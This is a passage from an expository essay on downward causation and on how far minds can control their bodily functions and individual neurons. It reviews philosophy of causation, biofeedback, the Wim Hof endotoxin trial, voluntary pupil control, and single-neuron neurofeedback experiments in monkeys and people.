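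Kim instead replied that he was concerned with causation as production, a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained this relation clearly. It can't simply be sufficiency, since a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant but doesn't cause it.

This dispute matters less to the question of control than it might seem, because control requires only that a neuron's state depend on the thinker's choice. Kim may be right that only the movement of ions across its membrane drives a neuron to fire. The thinker can still control the neuron if her intention determines whether those ions move, even if it adds no force of its own.

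### Wholes and their parts

A different reply is that the term "downward causation" misdescribes something ordinary. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, accept that higher-level things can be causes but deny that a whole causes changes in its own parts. The difficulty lies in the relation between whole and part, not in size. A virus can kill a general, but it isn't one of her working parts. We expect a cause to be distinct from its effect and usually to come first, whereas a whole and its parts occupy the same place at the same time. Causation also usually runs in one direction, but a change in the parts is a change in the whole, and a change in the whole is a change in at least some of the parts.

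Craver and Bechtel call this relation constitution. To show how people confuse it with causation, they borrow an example that the philosopher Patricia Churchland found in a Betty Crocker cookbook. The book correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but then adds that the molecules produce heat by rubbing together, when in fact their faster motion is the heat.

When a man called Hal begins a game of tennis, his muscle cells start using more glucose. Craver and Bechtel explain this apparent effect of the whole man on his cells in two steps. First, Hal's playing tennis consists partly in nerve signals reaching his muscles. Second, those signals cause the muscle cells to use up their immediate supply of energy, which triggers the reactions that break down more glucose. The first step is constitution and the second is ordinary causation between parts, so the whole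 does not also act on its parts. Sperry's wheel can probably be explained by constitution alone. Craver and Bechtel describe a man who pushes a cart full of hotdogs to a street corner. The hotdogs move with the cart, but the cart's movement doesn't cause theirs because it includes theirs.

We can treat the woman's decision to relax in the same way. It consists of activity in some of her neurons, and that activity causes changes in other neurons, or in the same neurons a little later. On this account, her decision can alter her brain, but it can't cause the activity it consists of, since that activity is already going on when she decides.

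This distinction is harder to test than to draw. Neuroscientists look for the parts of a mechanism much as they look for causes. They might damage a brain region to see whether memory suffers, or give a volunteer a memory task to see which regions become active. Craver turned this practice into a criterion by which something is a working part if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes it. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that the second half conflicts with Woodward's definition of an intervention.

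Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and the folding consists of these events. To show that changing the folding changes the cells, a botanist would need an intervention that affects the cells only through the folding. But the folding supervenes on the cells, so anything that changes it must also change something in them. If the folding doesn't cause that change, the intervention must have reached the cells by a separate route. Baumgartner and Gebharter call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it affects the folding and the cells along separate paths. They prove that every intervention on a whole is fat-handed. Craver's criterion, taken strictly, therefore implies that mechanisms have no working parts.

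Woodward relaxed his definition in 2011, so that an intervention on something may also change whatever that thing supervenes on. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the folding and the events in the cells would then count as causes of each other, which Craver and Bechtel deny. To avoid this, Baumgartner and Gebharter add the condition that X causes Y only if some possible intervention changes X first and Y strictly later. Even so, the result of any one experiment fits two explanations equally well. The folding may consist of the events in the cells, or the touch may cause both. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore argue from the whole series of experiments. If researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaves fold, and all of them also change the cells, the best explanation is that the folding consists of the events in the cells. This argument is inductive, so a later experiment could overturn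 its conclusion.

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on The Brains Blog, proposes that experimenters who seem to intervene on a whole are really intervening on its input. This seems a fair description of a typical experiment on thought. When an experimenter asks a volunteer to picture her mother's face, the request is an input, and the volunteer's thought and some of her neurons change together. If supervenience holds, no equipment will let the experimenter change the thought without changing any neurons.

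But the comparison in the table doesn't require that. The experimenter can ask for the same thought many times. The neural details will vary between trials, so they can check whether a later effect correlates with the thought or only with some of the details.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

Hofstadter also argues for the mind's causal power by analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to construct, in a formal system of arithmetic, a sentence that means in effect that it has no proof in that system. If the system is consistent, the sentence has no proof, and we can see this from its meaning without searching through possible proofs. Hofstadter describes the meaning as having a kind of downward causal power over the sentence, and he suggests that the "I" in a brain has a similar power over the brain's particles.

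Nenu (2022), in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind*, argues that the theorem adds nothing, partly because the word "cause" changes meaning between the two halves of the analogy. Nothing happens in arithmetic, so a sentence's meaning may explain why it has no proof but cannot make anything happen. Events do happen in a brain, and the question was what causes them.

Nenu also points out that chess can illustrate high-level reasons without any mathematical logic. For example, a position might show White's dark-squared bishop out in the open, although the two pawns that hem it in at the start have never moved. The original bishop couldn't have got out, and this one can't be a promoted pawn because all eight white pawns are still on the board. So we know, without trying any moves, that no legal sequence leads to this position.

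Nenu's most technical objection is that a sentence's meaning doesn't always settle whether it has a proof. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. If Hofstadter were right, all of them should be provable. But "provable" can be expressed in arithmetic in more than one way, and later logicians found that such a sentence can be provable, undecidable or refutable, depending on the version used. Hofstadter could restrict his claim to the standard versions, where the sentence is provable. But a logician has to know how a formula was constructed to tell whether it is a standard version, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a self arises from neurons.

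These objections don't affect the domino example. Nenu sympathises with Hofstadter's view that a high-level explanation can be the most useful one, and dominoes, unlike arithmetical sentences, do push each other. The reviewer in *Going loopy over consciousness*, published in Physics World, goes further. The reviewer sees "no escape" from the argument about 641 and considers it arbitrary to treat explanations in terms of particles as more fundamental than others. The reviewer is less impressed by the appeal to self-reference, because Gödel's sentences refer to themselves without being conscious and most conscious thoughts aren't about oneself.

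The reviewer mainly objects that Hofstadter disowns his own example later in the book, when he says that free will can't push matter around because physical law is enough to determine what matter does. The reviewer replies that laws don't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations. That is true, but particles do exert forces on one another, and Hofstadter could restate his point in terms of forces. Nenu reads Hofstadter as a reductionist who thinks downward causation is ultimately an illusion, though one that helps us understand things. If Nenu is right, Hofstadter conceded more than he needed to, because on Woodward's account the number of dominoes in the input makes a real difference to the divisor stretch, even though each domino falls only when something physical knocks it over.

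### What a decision can change

All of these accounts except Kim's allow a decision to alter neurons that fire after it, and Kim's does too if intentions reduce to physical states. The debate gives no reason to think that a mind is in principle unable to access or control its implementation. It does count against the idea that a thought could select the neural activity it consists of, and a thinker could at most influence the activity that comes next.

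It is less clear whether consciousness contributes anything to this control. An experimenter can compare trials in which a monkey has an intention with trials in which it doesn't. But to test whether the conscious feel matters, the experimenter would have to remove it while keeping everything else about the intention the same, and nobody knows how to do that.

Experiments are needed to find out how finely a decision can control activity in the brain. Some theorists use a measure called effective information to compare the causal strength of different levels, but for a single neuron the table shows what to look for. The monkey cannot make neuron Z fire by intending to reach left, because Z fires after only one of that intention's three realizers. It could control Z if it had, or could learn, another intention that was followed by Z firing however the brain realized it. To find out whether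 such an intention exists, a researcher has to record from the neuron, give the animal a reason to make it fire, and see whether it learns to do so.

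## The human body and its involuntary functions

People's control over their bodies varies a good deal, though their inability to command their hearts, glands or immune cells makes it seem natural that a mind in a machine would be unable to access or control its circuits. A person can raise an arm at will, hold their breath for a short time, and speed up their heart by running upstairs, but cannot release more insulin just by deciding to.

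### Two sets of nerves

The somatic nervous system connects the brain and spinal cord to the skeletal muscles, which move the limbs, face, tongue and eyes. The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, many glands, and the smooth muscle in the blood vessels, airways, gut, bladder and pupils. Its two main branches often have opposite effects. The sympathetic branch speeds up the heart, widens the pupils and makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline, while the parasympathetic branch slows the heart, narrows the pupils and promotes digestion.

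Some organs and cells need little input from nerves. A transplanted heart has lost its nerve supply but keeps beating, because its own pacemaker cells set the rhythm. The thyroid gland responds mainly to a hormone in the blood. Immune cells respond to chemicals around them, including adrenaline, and most have no nerve fibre of their own.

The division between the somatic and autonomic nervous systems doesn't quite match the division between voluntary and involuntary. The diaphragm is a skeletal muscle with a somatic nerve, yet the brainstem keeps it working during sleep. The autonomic system is also connected to the parts of the brain that plan and decide. *Neurocardiology*, a 2026 review, describes a network running from the forebrain to the spinal cord that combines emotional, cognitive and respiratory signals to regulate the heart. Xu, Ogasawara and colleagues traced one such route in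 monkeys (*A prefrontal cortex-hypothalamus circuit for heart rate control in non-human primates*, 2026). Electrically stimulating a small area of the prefrontal cortex quickly slowed the heart, and inactivating that area sped it up. These results don't show whether a monkey can use this pathway on purpose.

### Moving without choosing muscle fibres

Even in the somatic system, people choose a movement but not the muscle fibres that produce it. Each motor neuron in the spinal cord connects to a group of muscle fibres, from around ten in the muscles that turn the eye to more than a thousand in the calf. When the neuron fires, all the fibres in its group contract. As a muscle pulls harder, the spinal cord generally activates small motor neurons before large ones, and the person cannot choose the order.

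A person can write her name on paper with her fingers, or in large letters on a blackboard with her elbow and shoulder, and the shape will be much the same. She has evidently learned something about the shape that doesn't specify particular muscles. In the 1920s the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein filmed workers hitting a chisel and found that the hammer's path varied less from blow to blow than their joint angles did. The workers' joints compensated for one another without anyone working out the angles. This is control by content, where the content is a goal, such as where the hammer should land.

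### How infants learn to use their limbs

A newborn doesn't know which efforts will move which limb. In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee tied a cord from infants' ankles to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. The infants, who were two or three months old, soon kicked much more. Infants who saw the mobile move regardless of what they did showed no such increase. In later experiments by Carolyn Rovee-Collier and colleagues, three-month-olds learned which leg moved the mobile. They came to favour the leg that was attached to it, and changed legs when the experimenters moved the cord.

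Infants also need to observe what their limbs are doing. In 1995 Audrey van der Meer and colleagues hung small weights from newborns' wrists to pull their arms down. The babies resisted the pull with an arm they could see, even if they saw it only on a video screen, and let the other arm drop. Infants begin to reach for objects at about four months, and they learn to do it in different ways. The psychologist Esther Thelen followed four infants and found that one, who flapped his arms vigorously, had to learn to calm them, while a quieter infant had to learn to use more force.

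A newly conscious system might have to learn about its own parts in a similar way, by producing varied outputs and noticing what followed. But infants are helped by being born with reflexes and with nerves already connected to the right muscles, and they have only a few limbs to learn to control. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If a person could activate one neuron a second and observe the effect, she would need about 2,700 years to try them all. A mind learning to control its elements by trial and error would have to test them in groups or begin with a map supplied by evolution or a designer.

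### Neal Miller's paralysed rats

If infants learn to control their limbs by trying things and noticing the results, people might be able to learn to control their hearts the same way. In the 1950s many psychologists thought they couldn't, because they believed that rewards could train only the skeletal muscles. They thought autonomic responses could be trained only by association, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food.

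The psychologist Neal Miller set out to show that rewards could train both. He and his colleagues first taught thirsty dogs to salivate more or less in return for water. But the dogs also changed their posture, which might have set off the salivation. According to *Biofeedback and Self-Regulation*, a page on a website devoted to Miller's work, he then gave rats curare to rule this out. Curare paralyses the skeletal muscles but leaves the heart beating. A machine breathed for the rats, so they could not change their heart rate by moving or by breathing differently. When a rat's heart rate changed in the desired direction, the experimenters rewarded the rat by stimulating its brain.

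Miller's laboratory published twenty studies between 1966 and 1974. The Society for Neuroscience's obituary *Neal Elgar Miller* lists what the rats seemed to control: heart rate, blood pressure, urine output, contractions of the gut and uterus, and even the blood vessels in particular parts of the body. The effect later disappeared. *Visceral Learning* (2017), a chapter by Dworkin and Miller that first appeared in 1974, reports that the laboratory put 2,040 rats through a long series of small experiments, usually with two to five animals each, to find out what had made the original ones work. Miller concluded that visceral learning "remains an open question".

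Nobody has satisfactorily explained the early results. The dose of curare and how a rat is handled beforehand can both strongly affect its heart rate. Some critics also argued that curare blocked the vagus nerve, the main parasympathetic nerve to the heart. If so, the failures provide little evidence about rats that haven't received curare.

Even if the paralysed rats had learned to change their heart rate, this would not have shown that they controlled it directly. A paralysed rat can still try to run, and when people who are paralysed but awake try to tense their muscles, their heart rate and blood pressure rise although nothing moves. The rats could therefore have learned to change their heart rate by attempting to move. Control of an organ is indirect if a person or animal produces the effect by voluntarily doing something else, such as attempting a movement. Direct control needs no such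 intermediate act, although the signal still passes through many neurons, as it does when someone raises an arm.

Rats not given curare have since learned to slow their hearts. Yoshimoto, Morikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Top-down brain circuits for operant bradycardia*, stimulated one part of a rat's brain as feedback about its heart rate and another as a reward. The rats' hearts slowed within 30 minutes, and after five days of three-hour sessions their heart rates had fallen by about half. The researchers traced a pathway from the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, through the thalamus and hypothalamus to the neurons that slow the heart. Inactivating the connection from the cingulate cortex to the thalamus prevented the effect, and stimulating it with a rhythmic signal slowed the heart in the same way.

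This is better evidence than Miller had, because it identifies a pathway that the learned response needs. But a rat that isn't paralysed can relax its muscles or breathe more slowly, and the same pathway might slow the heart when the animal is calm. The rats' hearts also stayed slow for at least ten days after training, which looks more like a lower set point for heart rate than something a rat does by choice.

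### Biofeedback in people

People usually get little information about their blood pressure. Biofeedback measures a bodily function and shows the result to the person, who then tries to change it. Miller's group worked with patients paralysed by gunshot wounds, whose blood pressure was so low that they fainted when they sat up. The patients watched their readings and learned to raise them. At first they did so indirectly, by thinking about emotional, often sexual, matters, which raise blood pressure anyway.

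*Biofeedback and Self-Regulation* explains the patients' success by four conditions for learning that Miller had proposed with the sociologist John Dollard: a drive, a cue, a response and a reward. The patients badly wanted to stop fainting, the display provided a cue, emotional thoughts provided a first response, and even a tiny rise in the reading was rewarding. The page contrasts them with the rats, which had no display of their heart rate. This difference may be part of the explanation, although each reward also gave a rat some information about its heart.

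The page mentions people who learned to make one arm blush while the other turned pale. This is harder to attribute to emotion, which would presumably affect both arms, but they might have done it by imagining that one hand was warm and the other cold. The page also cites toilet training as proof that everyone learns some autonomic control. Toilet training only partly supports this, because part of what a child learns is to use the outer sphincter of the bladder, a skeletal muscle controlled by a somatic nerve.

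### The endotoxin trial

Wim Hof, a Dutchman with several world records for withstanding cold, teaches a method that combines breathing exercises, meditation and exposure to cold. Kox, van Eijk and colleagues (2014), in *Voluntary activation of the sympathetic nervous system*, tested whether other people could use the method to influence their immune response.

The trial compared 12 healthy young men who had trained for about ten days with 12 who had not. The trained men had learned to take about 30 deep, fast breaths, breathe out and hold their breath for two or three minutes, then repeat the cycle. They had also stood barefoot in snow and swum in icy water. Every man then received an injection of endotoxin, a component of bacteria that causes a brief fever and flu-like symptoms without an infection. The trained men began the breathing exercises half an hour before the injection and continued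 for two and a half hours after it, with Hof coaching them.

The trained men started the day with an average of 1.02 nanomoles of adrenaline per litre of blood, compared with 0.35 in the untrained men, and had reached 2.08 by the time of the injection. Kox and colleagues also measured cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. Levels of three cytokines that promote inflammation were 51 to 57% lower in the trained group, and the level of IL-10, which restrains inflammation, was 194% higher. At their peak, the trained men's symptoms were 56% milder than those of the untrained men.

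The men had no direct control over their immune cells. Fast breathing removes carbon dioxide and makes the blood more alkaline, and holding the breath then lowers the blood's oxygen level. In the trained men, oxygen saturation fell briefly to about 50%, compared with a healthy level of above 95%. Both changes stimulate the release of adrenaline, which acts on immune cells. In an earlier experiment, infusing bicarbonate into hyperventilating people eliminated the rise in adrenaline, so the rise depended on blood chemistry. When other researchers injected adrenaline before endotoxin, IL-10 also rose. The men only had to control their breathing, and the adrenaline response would have been the same had they known nothing about adrenaline.

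The trial is small, and its comparison cannot separate the effect of the breathing from that of coaching or expectation, because the untrained men did nothing during the test. The trained men's adrenaline was also raised before they started the breathing exercises, which the exercises alone do not explain. The researchers also replaced three untrained men who had reacted very weakly to endotoxin, which made the control group look more inflamed. They suspected a dosing error because all three had received endotoxin from the same ampoule and had reacted far less than any of 112 men in earlier studies.

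Later experiments on the method support the indirect explanation. The breathing exercise raised adrenaline about as much without the long breath holds as with them, and the effects did not depend on how long people had trained or who had trained them. If the men had been learning to control their adrenal glands directly, we would expect longer training to strengthen the effects. The method may also help patients. *An add-on training program involving breathing exercises, cold exposure, and meditation* (2019), a small trial in people with axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, reported reduced inflammation and disease activity.

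### Control of the pupil

The pupil has two muscles, one that narrows it and one that widens it, and the autonomic nervous system controls both. Mathôt (2018) explains in *Pupillometry* that pupils narrow in bright light or when the eyes focus on something near, and widen with arousal or mental effort. Anyone can therefore change their pupil size indirectly by looking at a nearby object or doing a hard sum. Thinking about the sun also narrows the pupils slightly.

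D.W., a 23-year-old psychology student, seemed to be able to do more. *Direct voluntary control of pupil constriction and dilation* (Eberhardt, Grön and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of his pupils while he changed their size on command, and compares these changes with each of the ordinary responses. His pupil was initially about 5 mm wide.

| Condition | Average change in diameter of left pupil |
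|---|---|
| Brighter screen | −1.5 mm |
| Darker screen | +1.3 mm |
| Looking at a nearer object | −0.55 mm |
| Looking at a more distant object | +0.13 mm |
| Mental arithmetic | +0.2 mm |
| Narrowing the pupil on command | −2.4 mm |
| Widening the pupil on command | +0.8 mm |

D.W. changed the size of his pupils on command under constant light, so the light reflex was not responsible. Imagining something bright or dark has a much smaller effect on pupil size. Mental effort widened his pupils only a quarter as much as he could widen them on command. He could chat easily while controlling his pupils, and his skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, did not rise when he widened them.

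Focusing is harder to rule out. When D.W. narrowed his pupil, the focus of his eye also shifted by nearly 8 dioptres, as if he were looking at something very close. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore tested his sight at distances too short for him to focus on. He could make out fine shapes as close as about 12 cm with a normal pupil and about 7 cm with a narrowed one. They argue that he was already focusing as hard as he could, so the improvement must have come from the smaller pupil. But this assumes his ordinary effort was his maximum, and he may have focused harder when he narrowed his pupil. Widening is stronger evidence for direct control, because his focus hardly changed when he did it.

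D.W. said that he felt the muscles of his pupils and moved them directly. He discovered the ability at about 16, when he tried to relax his eyes after long sessions of computer games and a friend noticed that one pupil had shrunk. He then practised by trying to separate focusing from turning his eyes inward, using the resulting double vision as feedback. So he may have begun with an indirect method and later stopped needing it. A brain scan showed more activity in areas involved in planning and starting movements when he changed his pupils than when light changed them, but the statistical threshold was lenient, and the scan could not show how the signals reached his eyes. Eberhardt and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and allow that he may use an indirect method that nobody has thought of.

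Most people do not gain voluntary control of their pupils through repeated pupil responses to a signal. *No evidence of conditioning of pupillary constriction despite overtraining* reports that extensive training failed to establish a conditioned narrowing of the pupil. Training with feedback on pupil size works better. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023) trained 28 volunteers for three days, using a circle on a screen that changed size with the volunteer's pupil. The volunteers imagined frightening or joyful situations to widen their pupils, and relaxed and attended to their breathing to narrow them. A control group of 28 used the same strategies but saw a recording of somebody else's circle.

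Volunteers given real feedback on their pupil size gained more control over it and kept that control after the feedback circle was removed. Brain scans of trained volunteers also showed more activity in the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem neurons that regulates arousal, when they widened their pupils than when they narrowed them. The volunteers had changed the activity of these neurons without knowing their location in the brain. Their control was indirect, since it relied on imagery and relaxation, and fairly coarse, since heart rate also changed. In *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation* (2026), raising arousal this way increased pupil responses to neutral sounds as well as unpleasant ones.

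### Why vital functions might be hard to command

Deliberate interference with vital functions can do harm. Swimmers who hyperventilate before diving, for example, sometimes lose consciousness underwater because they have removed the carbon dioxide that would have made them want to breathe. Vital functions may have evolved to be beyond voluntary control because this is safer, much as Hofstadter thought people were lucky not to be able to reach their neurons, but this is a conjecture.

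Conscious attention would also regulate the heart poorly. Reflexes adjust blood pressure within a few heartbeats, including during sleep. People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare disorder of the automatic control of breathing, may breathe adequately while awake but need a ventilator at night. These examples show why the body needs automatic regulation, but they don't rule out a voluntary override as well, like the one for breathing. The Salk Institute (2024) reported a circuit in mice, running from the frontal cortex to the brainstem, that lets the animals control their breathing. Other functions may lack an override because it would be dangerous, or simply because it was never useful enough to evolve. Breathing has to fit around speech and swallowing, whereas an animal has less obvious need to choose its heart rate.

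### Three meanings of "cannot"

When someone says that people cannot control a bodily function, they may mean that the brain has no pathway for producing that effect. For example, a person cannot contract a single muscle fibre by itself, because its motor neuron activates a whole group of fibres, and practice will not change that. She would need an external device, such as a tiny electrode.

Alternatively, a pathway may exist, but the person may receive too little feedback to learn to use it. A display or some other signal could then make learning possible, and researchers have tried this even with single neurons. Or the person may be able to produce the effect only indirectly, as the men in the endotoxin trial did by breathing. Feedback can make indirect control more reliable, but the intermediate act may still have other, unwanted effects.

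It is often hard to tell why an attempt to control an involuntary function succeeds or fails. If someone fails to slow her heart by willing it, there may be no usable pathway, or she may never have had the right feedback. If she succeeds, she may have done it indirectly, by relaxing without noticing. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by giving her good feedback and a reason to succeed, then preventing or holding constant each intermediate act they can think of. Miller tried this with curare, and the difficulty of his experiments is one reason the answer for the heart is still uncertain.

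## People and monkeys controlling their own neurons

Since the 1960s, researchers have given people and animals live feedback on a single neuron in their brains and a reason to change its activity, and many of these subjects have succeeded. Hofstadter's claim that people cannot make their neurons fire faster or slower is therefore false if taken literally, at least for someone with an electrode in the brain.

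These experiments use a closed loop. A fine wire in the brain records the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that a nearby neuron produces when it fires. A computer uses a fixed rule to turn the spikes into a signal the subject can perceive, such as a click or a moving cursor. When the subject tries to change the signal, her attempt changes the neuron's firing, which changes the signal. The wire only records, so any change in firing has to come from the subject's own brain.

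Researchers call this kind of training neurofeedback, and most of it uses coarser signals than the firing of one neuron. For example, in *Voluntary control of intracortical oscillations for reconfiguration of network activity*, Corlier, Valderrama and colleagues (2016) trained seven neurosurgical patients to produce a brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles a second. Such a rhythm involves very many neurons at once, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone can control a particular one.

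### Monkeys rewarded for one neuron's firing

Eberhard Fetz published the classic single-neuron experiment in *Science* in 1969. He recorded from neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys, which sends out commands for movement, and gave the monkeys food when the chosen neuron fired fast enough. According to *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, each spike added a fixed amount to a signal on a display, and the signal faded with time. When the signal reached a threshold, the monkey received food and the signal reset to zero.

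If the signal fades with a time constant of τ seconds, a neuron firing steadily at r spikes a second will hold the signal at about rτ spikes' worth. With a time constant of half a second, for example, the neuron would have to fire about 20 times a second to reach a threshold of ten spikes. To train a monkey to lower a neuron's firing rate, the experimenters reversed the rule. Spikes then pulled the signal down and artificial pulses pushed it up, so the monkey earned food when the neuron was quiet.

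After several training sessions, Fetz's monkeys could raise the firing rates of newly found neurons by 50 to 500%. *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* notes that the monkey got neither food nor clicks during the periods Fetz used as a baseline.

A neuron in the motor cortex normally fires around the time of a movement, so a monkey might raise the neuron's firing rate just by bending an elbow. Neal Miller had the same problem with heart rate. In 1971, Fetz and Finocchio addressed it by rewarding a monkey only when the neuron fired while the arm muscles stayed quiet. The monkey learned to do this even with a neuron that had fired together with those muscles in other tasks. However, the monkey could still have been planning or imagining a movement, which muscle recordings would not reveal.

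Monkeys can also control neighbouring neurons separately to some extent. *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* reports that they learned to raise one neuron's firing rate while lowering that of another recorded by the same electrode.

### Thinking of one picture and not another

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start, which also lets researchers record from single neurons. *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (Cerf et al., 2010) reports an experiment with 12 such patients. Their electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, where some neurons respond strongly to one familiar person or place and hardly at all to others.

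The researchers first showed each patient about 110 pictures and looked for neurons that responded most to particular pictures. They then blended two of the pictures, such as one of Bill Clinton and one of George Bush, and asked the patient to bring out one of them. The computer compared the activity of the neurons that responded to each picture and made the picture with the stronger response clearer. Each trial lasted up to ten seconds.

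The patients made the target picture completely visible in 69% of trials, often at the first attempt. Some concentrated on the target, and others tried to make the competing picture fade. Scientific American's *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control* reports that both methods worked. Without live feedback, their success rate fell below a third. The feedback probably helped them concentrate, because a picture is easier to think about as it grows clearer.

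In Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, Christof Koch, one of the researchers, explains that the part of the brain storing the instruction to think of Clinton can excite the neurons that respond to Clinton and suppress those that respond to Bush, while leaving most others alone. The patient doesn't need to know where these neurons are.

This is a very clear case of control by content. The researchers had picked each neuron because it responded to a particular picture, and the patient made it fire by thinking about what was in the picture. Other, unrecorded neurons presumably responded to the same thought. The patients had this ability before the experiment, and the electrodes made it visible. It would be more surprising if someone could control a neuron without first knowing which thoughts excite it.

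### An arbitrarily chosen neuron

In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021) tried this with 11 epilepsy patients. They chose neurons that had a clear signal and fired at least once every two seconds on average, regardless of what the neurons responded to. Most were in the hippocampus or the amygdala, which are involved in memory and emotion. The chosen neuron's firing rate set the height of a red square on a screen, and the patient had to lift the square above a line and keep it there for half a second. The researchers gave no advice about how to do it.

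Each trial continued until the patient succeeded, and a random burst of firing would eventually have lifted the square too. Patel and colleagues therefore counted a session as successful learning if the neuron's average or peak firing rate rose significantly from trial to trial. By this measure, seven patients learned in 10 of the 17 sessions.

The higher peaks were partly a result of the design, because the researchers moved the line up when a patient was doing well and a trial could not end until the square had cleared the line. Better evidence that patients learned something comes from runs of at least 20 trials in which the line stayed in the same place. Patients finished these trials more and more quickly in the learning sessions, but not in the other sessions.

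The control was also fairly specific. Of 116 neighbouring neurons, 15 changed significantly around the moment of success, when about six would be expected to by chance. During learning sessions, the chosen neuron also came to fire less in step with its neighbours, and more in step in the other sessions. In Fetz's work, by contrast, Patel and colleagues cite pairs of one trained neuron and one that was only recorded, and about half of these pairs were highly correlated. But Patel and colleagues recorded only about seven neighbours per session, in regions with many millions of neurons, so they may have missed others that changed along with the chosen one.

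Some patients learned to control one neuron but not another. Neurons that already fired faster seemed easier to control. Sessions usually lasted less than an hour, so patients might have learned to control more neurons with more practice.

### Single motor units

People can try something similar without a brain implant. An electrode in a muscle can detect the firing of a motor unit, which is a motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls. In 1963 the anatomist John Basmajian reported in *Science* that people who could see and hear the activity of their motor units learned to activate one unit while keeping its neighbours inactive. Some could make a unit fire in rhythms that imitated a drum roll.

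This looks like control of individual neurons, but it seems to conflict with the fixed order in which the spinal cord normally activates them. In *The control and training of single motor units in isometric tasks*, Bräcklein, Barsakcioglu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can change that order. Seven volunteers practised for 14 days with pairs of motor units in the shin muscle that pulls the foot up. In each pair, one unit (A) started firing at a lower force than the other (B). A's firing rate moved a cursor sideways, and B's moved it upwards. The volunteers had to reach one target by activating A alone, another by activating both, and a third by activating B alone.

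They improved, hitting 41% of targets on the first day and 67% on the last. But they rarely activated B before A. In the last five days, they reached the B-only target without activating A in 1 to 7% of successful attempts, depending on which units the researchers had paired. They reached the A-only target without activating B in 76 to 94%.

The volunteers usually reached the B-only target by pulling the foot up quickly, which activated both units, and then slowly relaxing until A stopped firing and B continued. They described this movement in 95% of their reports on how they had reached the target. It can work because a motor neuron that has recently been active may keep firing on less input than it needed to start. The volunteers usually felt that they had control over B, and in a sense they did, but they controlled it by varying the force of the whole muscle. The feeling of controlling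 a unit is therefore poor evidence that the brain can send that unit a separate command.

Bräcklein and colleagues suggest that people in other studies who seemed to control motor units independently may have changed their posture or the direction of their pull. The same could be true of Basmajian's subjects. But Bräcklein and colleagues cite evidence from monkeys that the brain may have pathways that can activate motor units selectively. People might have such pathways too but be unable to use them deliberately, or need much longer than two weeks to learn how.

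### Three neurons on a plane

The difficulty with motor units is that they share an input. A simple model with three neurons shows why someone can still control any one of them. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be how far each neuron's firing rate is above or below its average, so that every state is a point in three-dimensional space. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 receive the same input, so that x₁ always equals x₃, while neuron 2 has a separate input. The neurons can then reach only states of the form (a, b, a), which all lie on a plane. A monkey can move around this plane by changing a and b.

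Now suppose the monkey is using these neurons to move a cursor, and the experimenter changes the rule that sets the cursor's speed, v.

| Rule | Speed in state (a, b, a) | What the monkey has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original: v = x₁ + x₃ | 2a | Raise a |
| New, within the plane: v = 2x₂ | 2b | Raise b instead |
| New, outside the plane: v = x₁ − x₃ | 0 | Make neurons 1 and 3 fire differently |

The monkey can learn the first new rule by using a pattern it already has for a new purpose. Under the second rule, nothing it can currently do moves the cursor, because a − a is always zero. If the reward depended only on the firing of neuron 1, as in Fetz's experiment, the monkey could succeed by raising a. Anyone not recording neuron 3 would then think the monkey had gained control of a single neuron.

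Sadtler, Quick and colleagues ran the real version of this experiment with two monkeys in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). They recorded spikes on 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. About ten patterns captured most of the activity that the recorded neurons shared. They called the ten-dimensional space of these patterns the intrinsic manifold, which corresponds to the plane in the model. Their computer translated the spikes into amounts of each pattern, then translated those amounts into cursor movement.

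This let the researchers scramble the rule in two ways. Sometimes they swapped the effects of the patterns, so the monkeys could still control the cursor with their usual patterns if they learned the new effects. At other times they swapped the electrodes' signals before the computer calculated the patterns, so good control required combinations of firing that the neurons didn't normally produce. The monkeys regained good control within hours when the new rule fitted their usual patterns, and learned little or nothing when it didn't.

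Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes from individual neurons. When they restored the original rule after the monkeys had used a rule within the manifold, the monkeys briefly performed worse, as we would expect if they had learned something. The monkeys did not show this effect after using a rule outside the manifold.

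Setting the rates of 90 neurons independently would take 90 independent patterns. With only ten, a monkey could set the rates of at most ten neurons independently, and those would determine the rates of the other 80. It could still control almost any single neuron that took part in at least one pattern, so Fetz's success doesn't conflict with the failures in this experiment. Ten is only an estimate. Sadtler and colleagues say they cannot give a true number of dimensions for the motor cortex, partly because it probably depends on what the animal is doing. They also suggest that these patterns may be closer than single neurons to the basic units of voluntary control.

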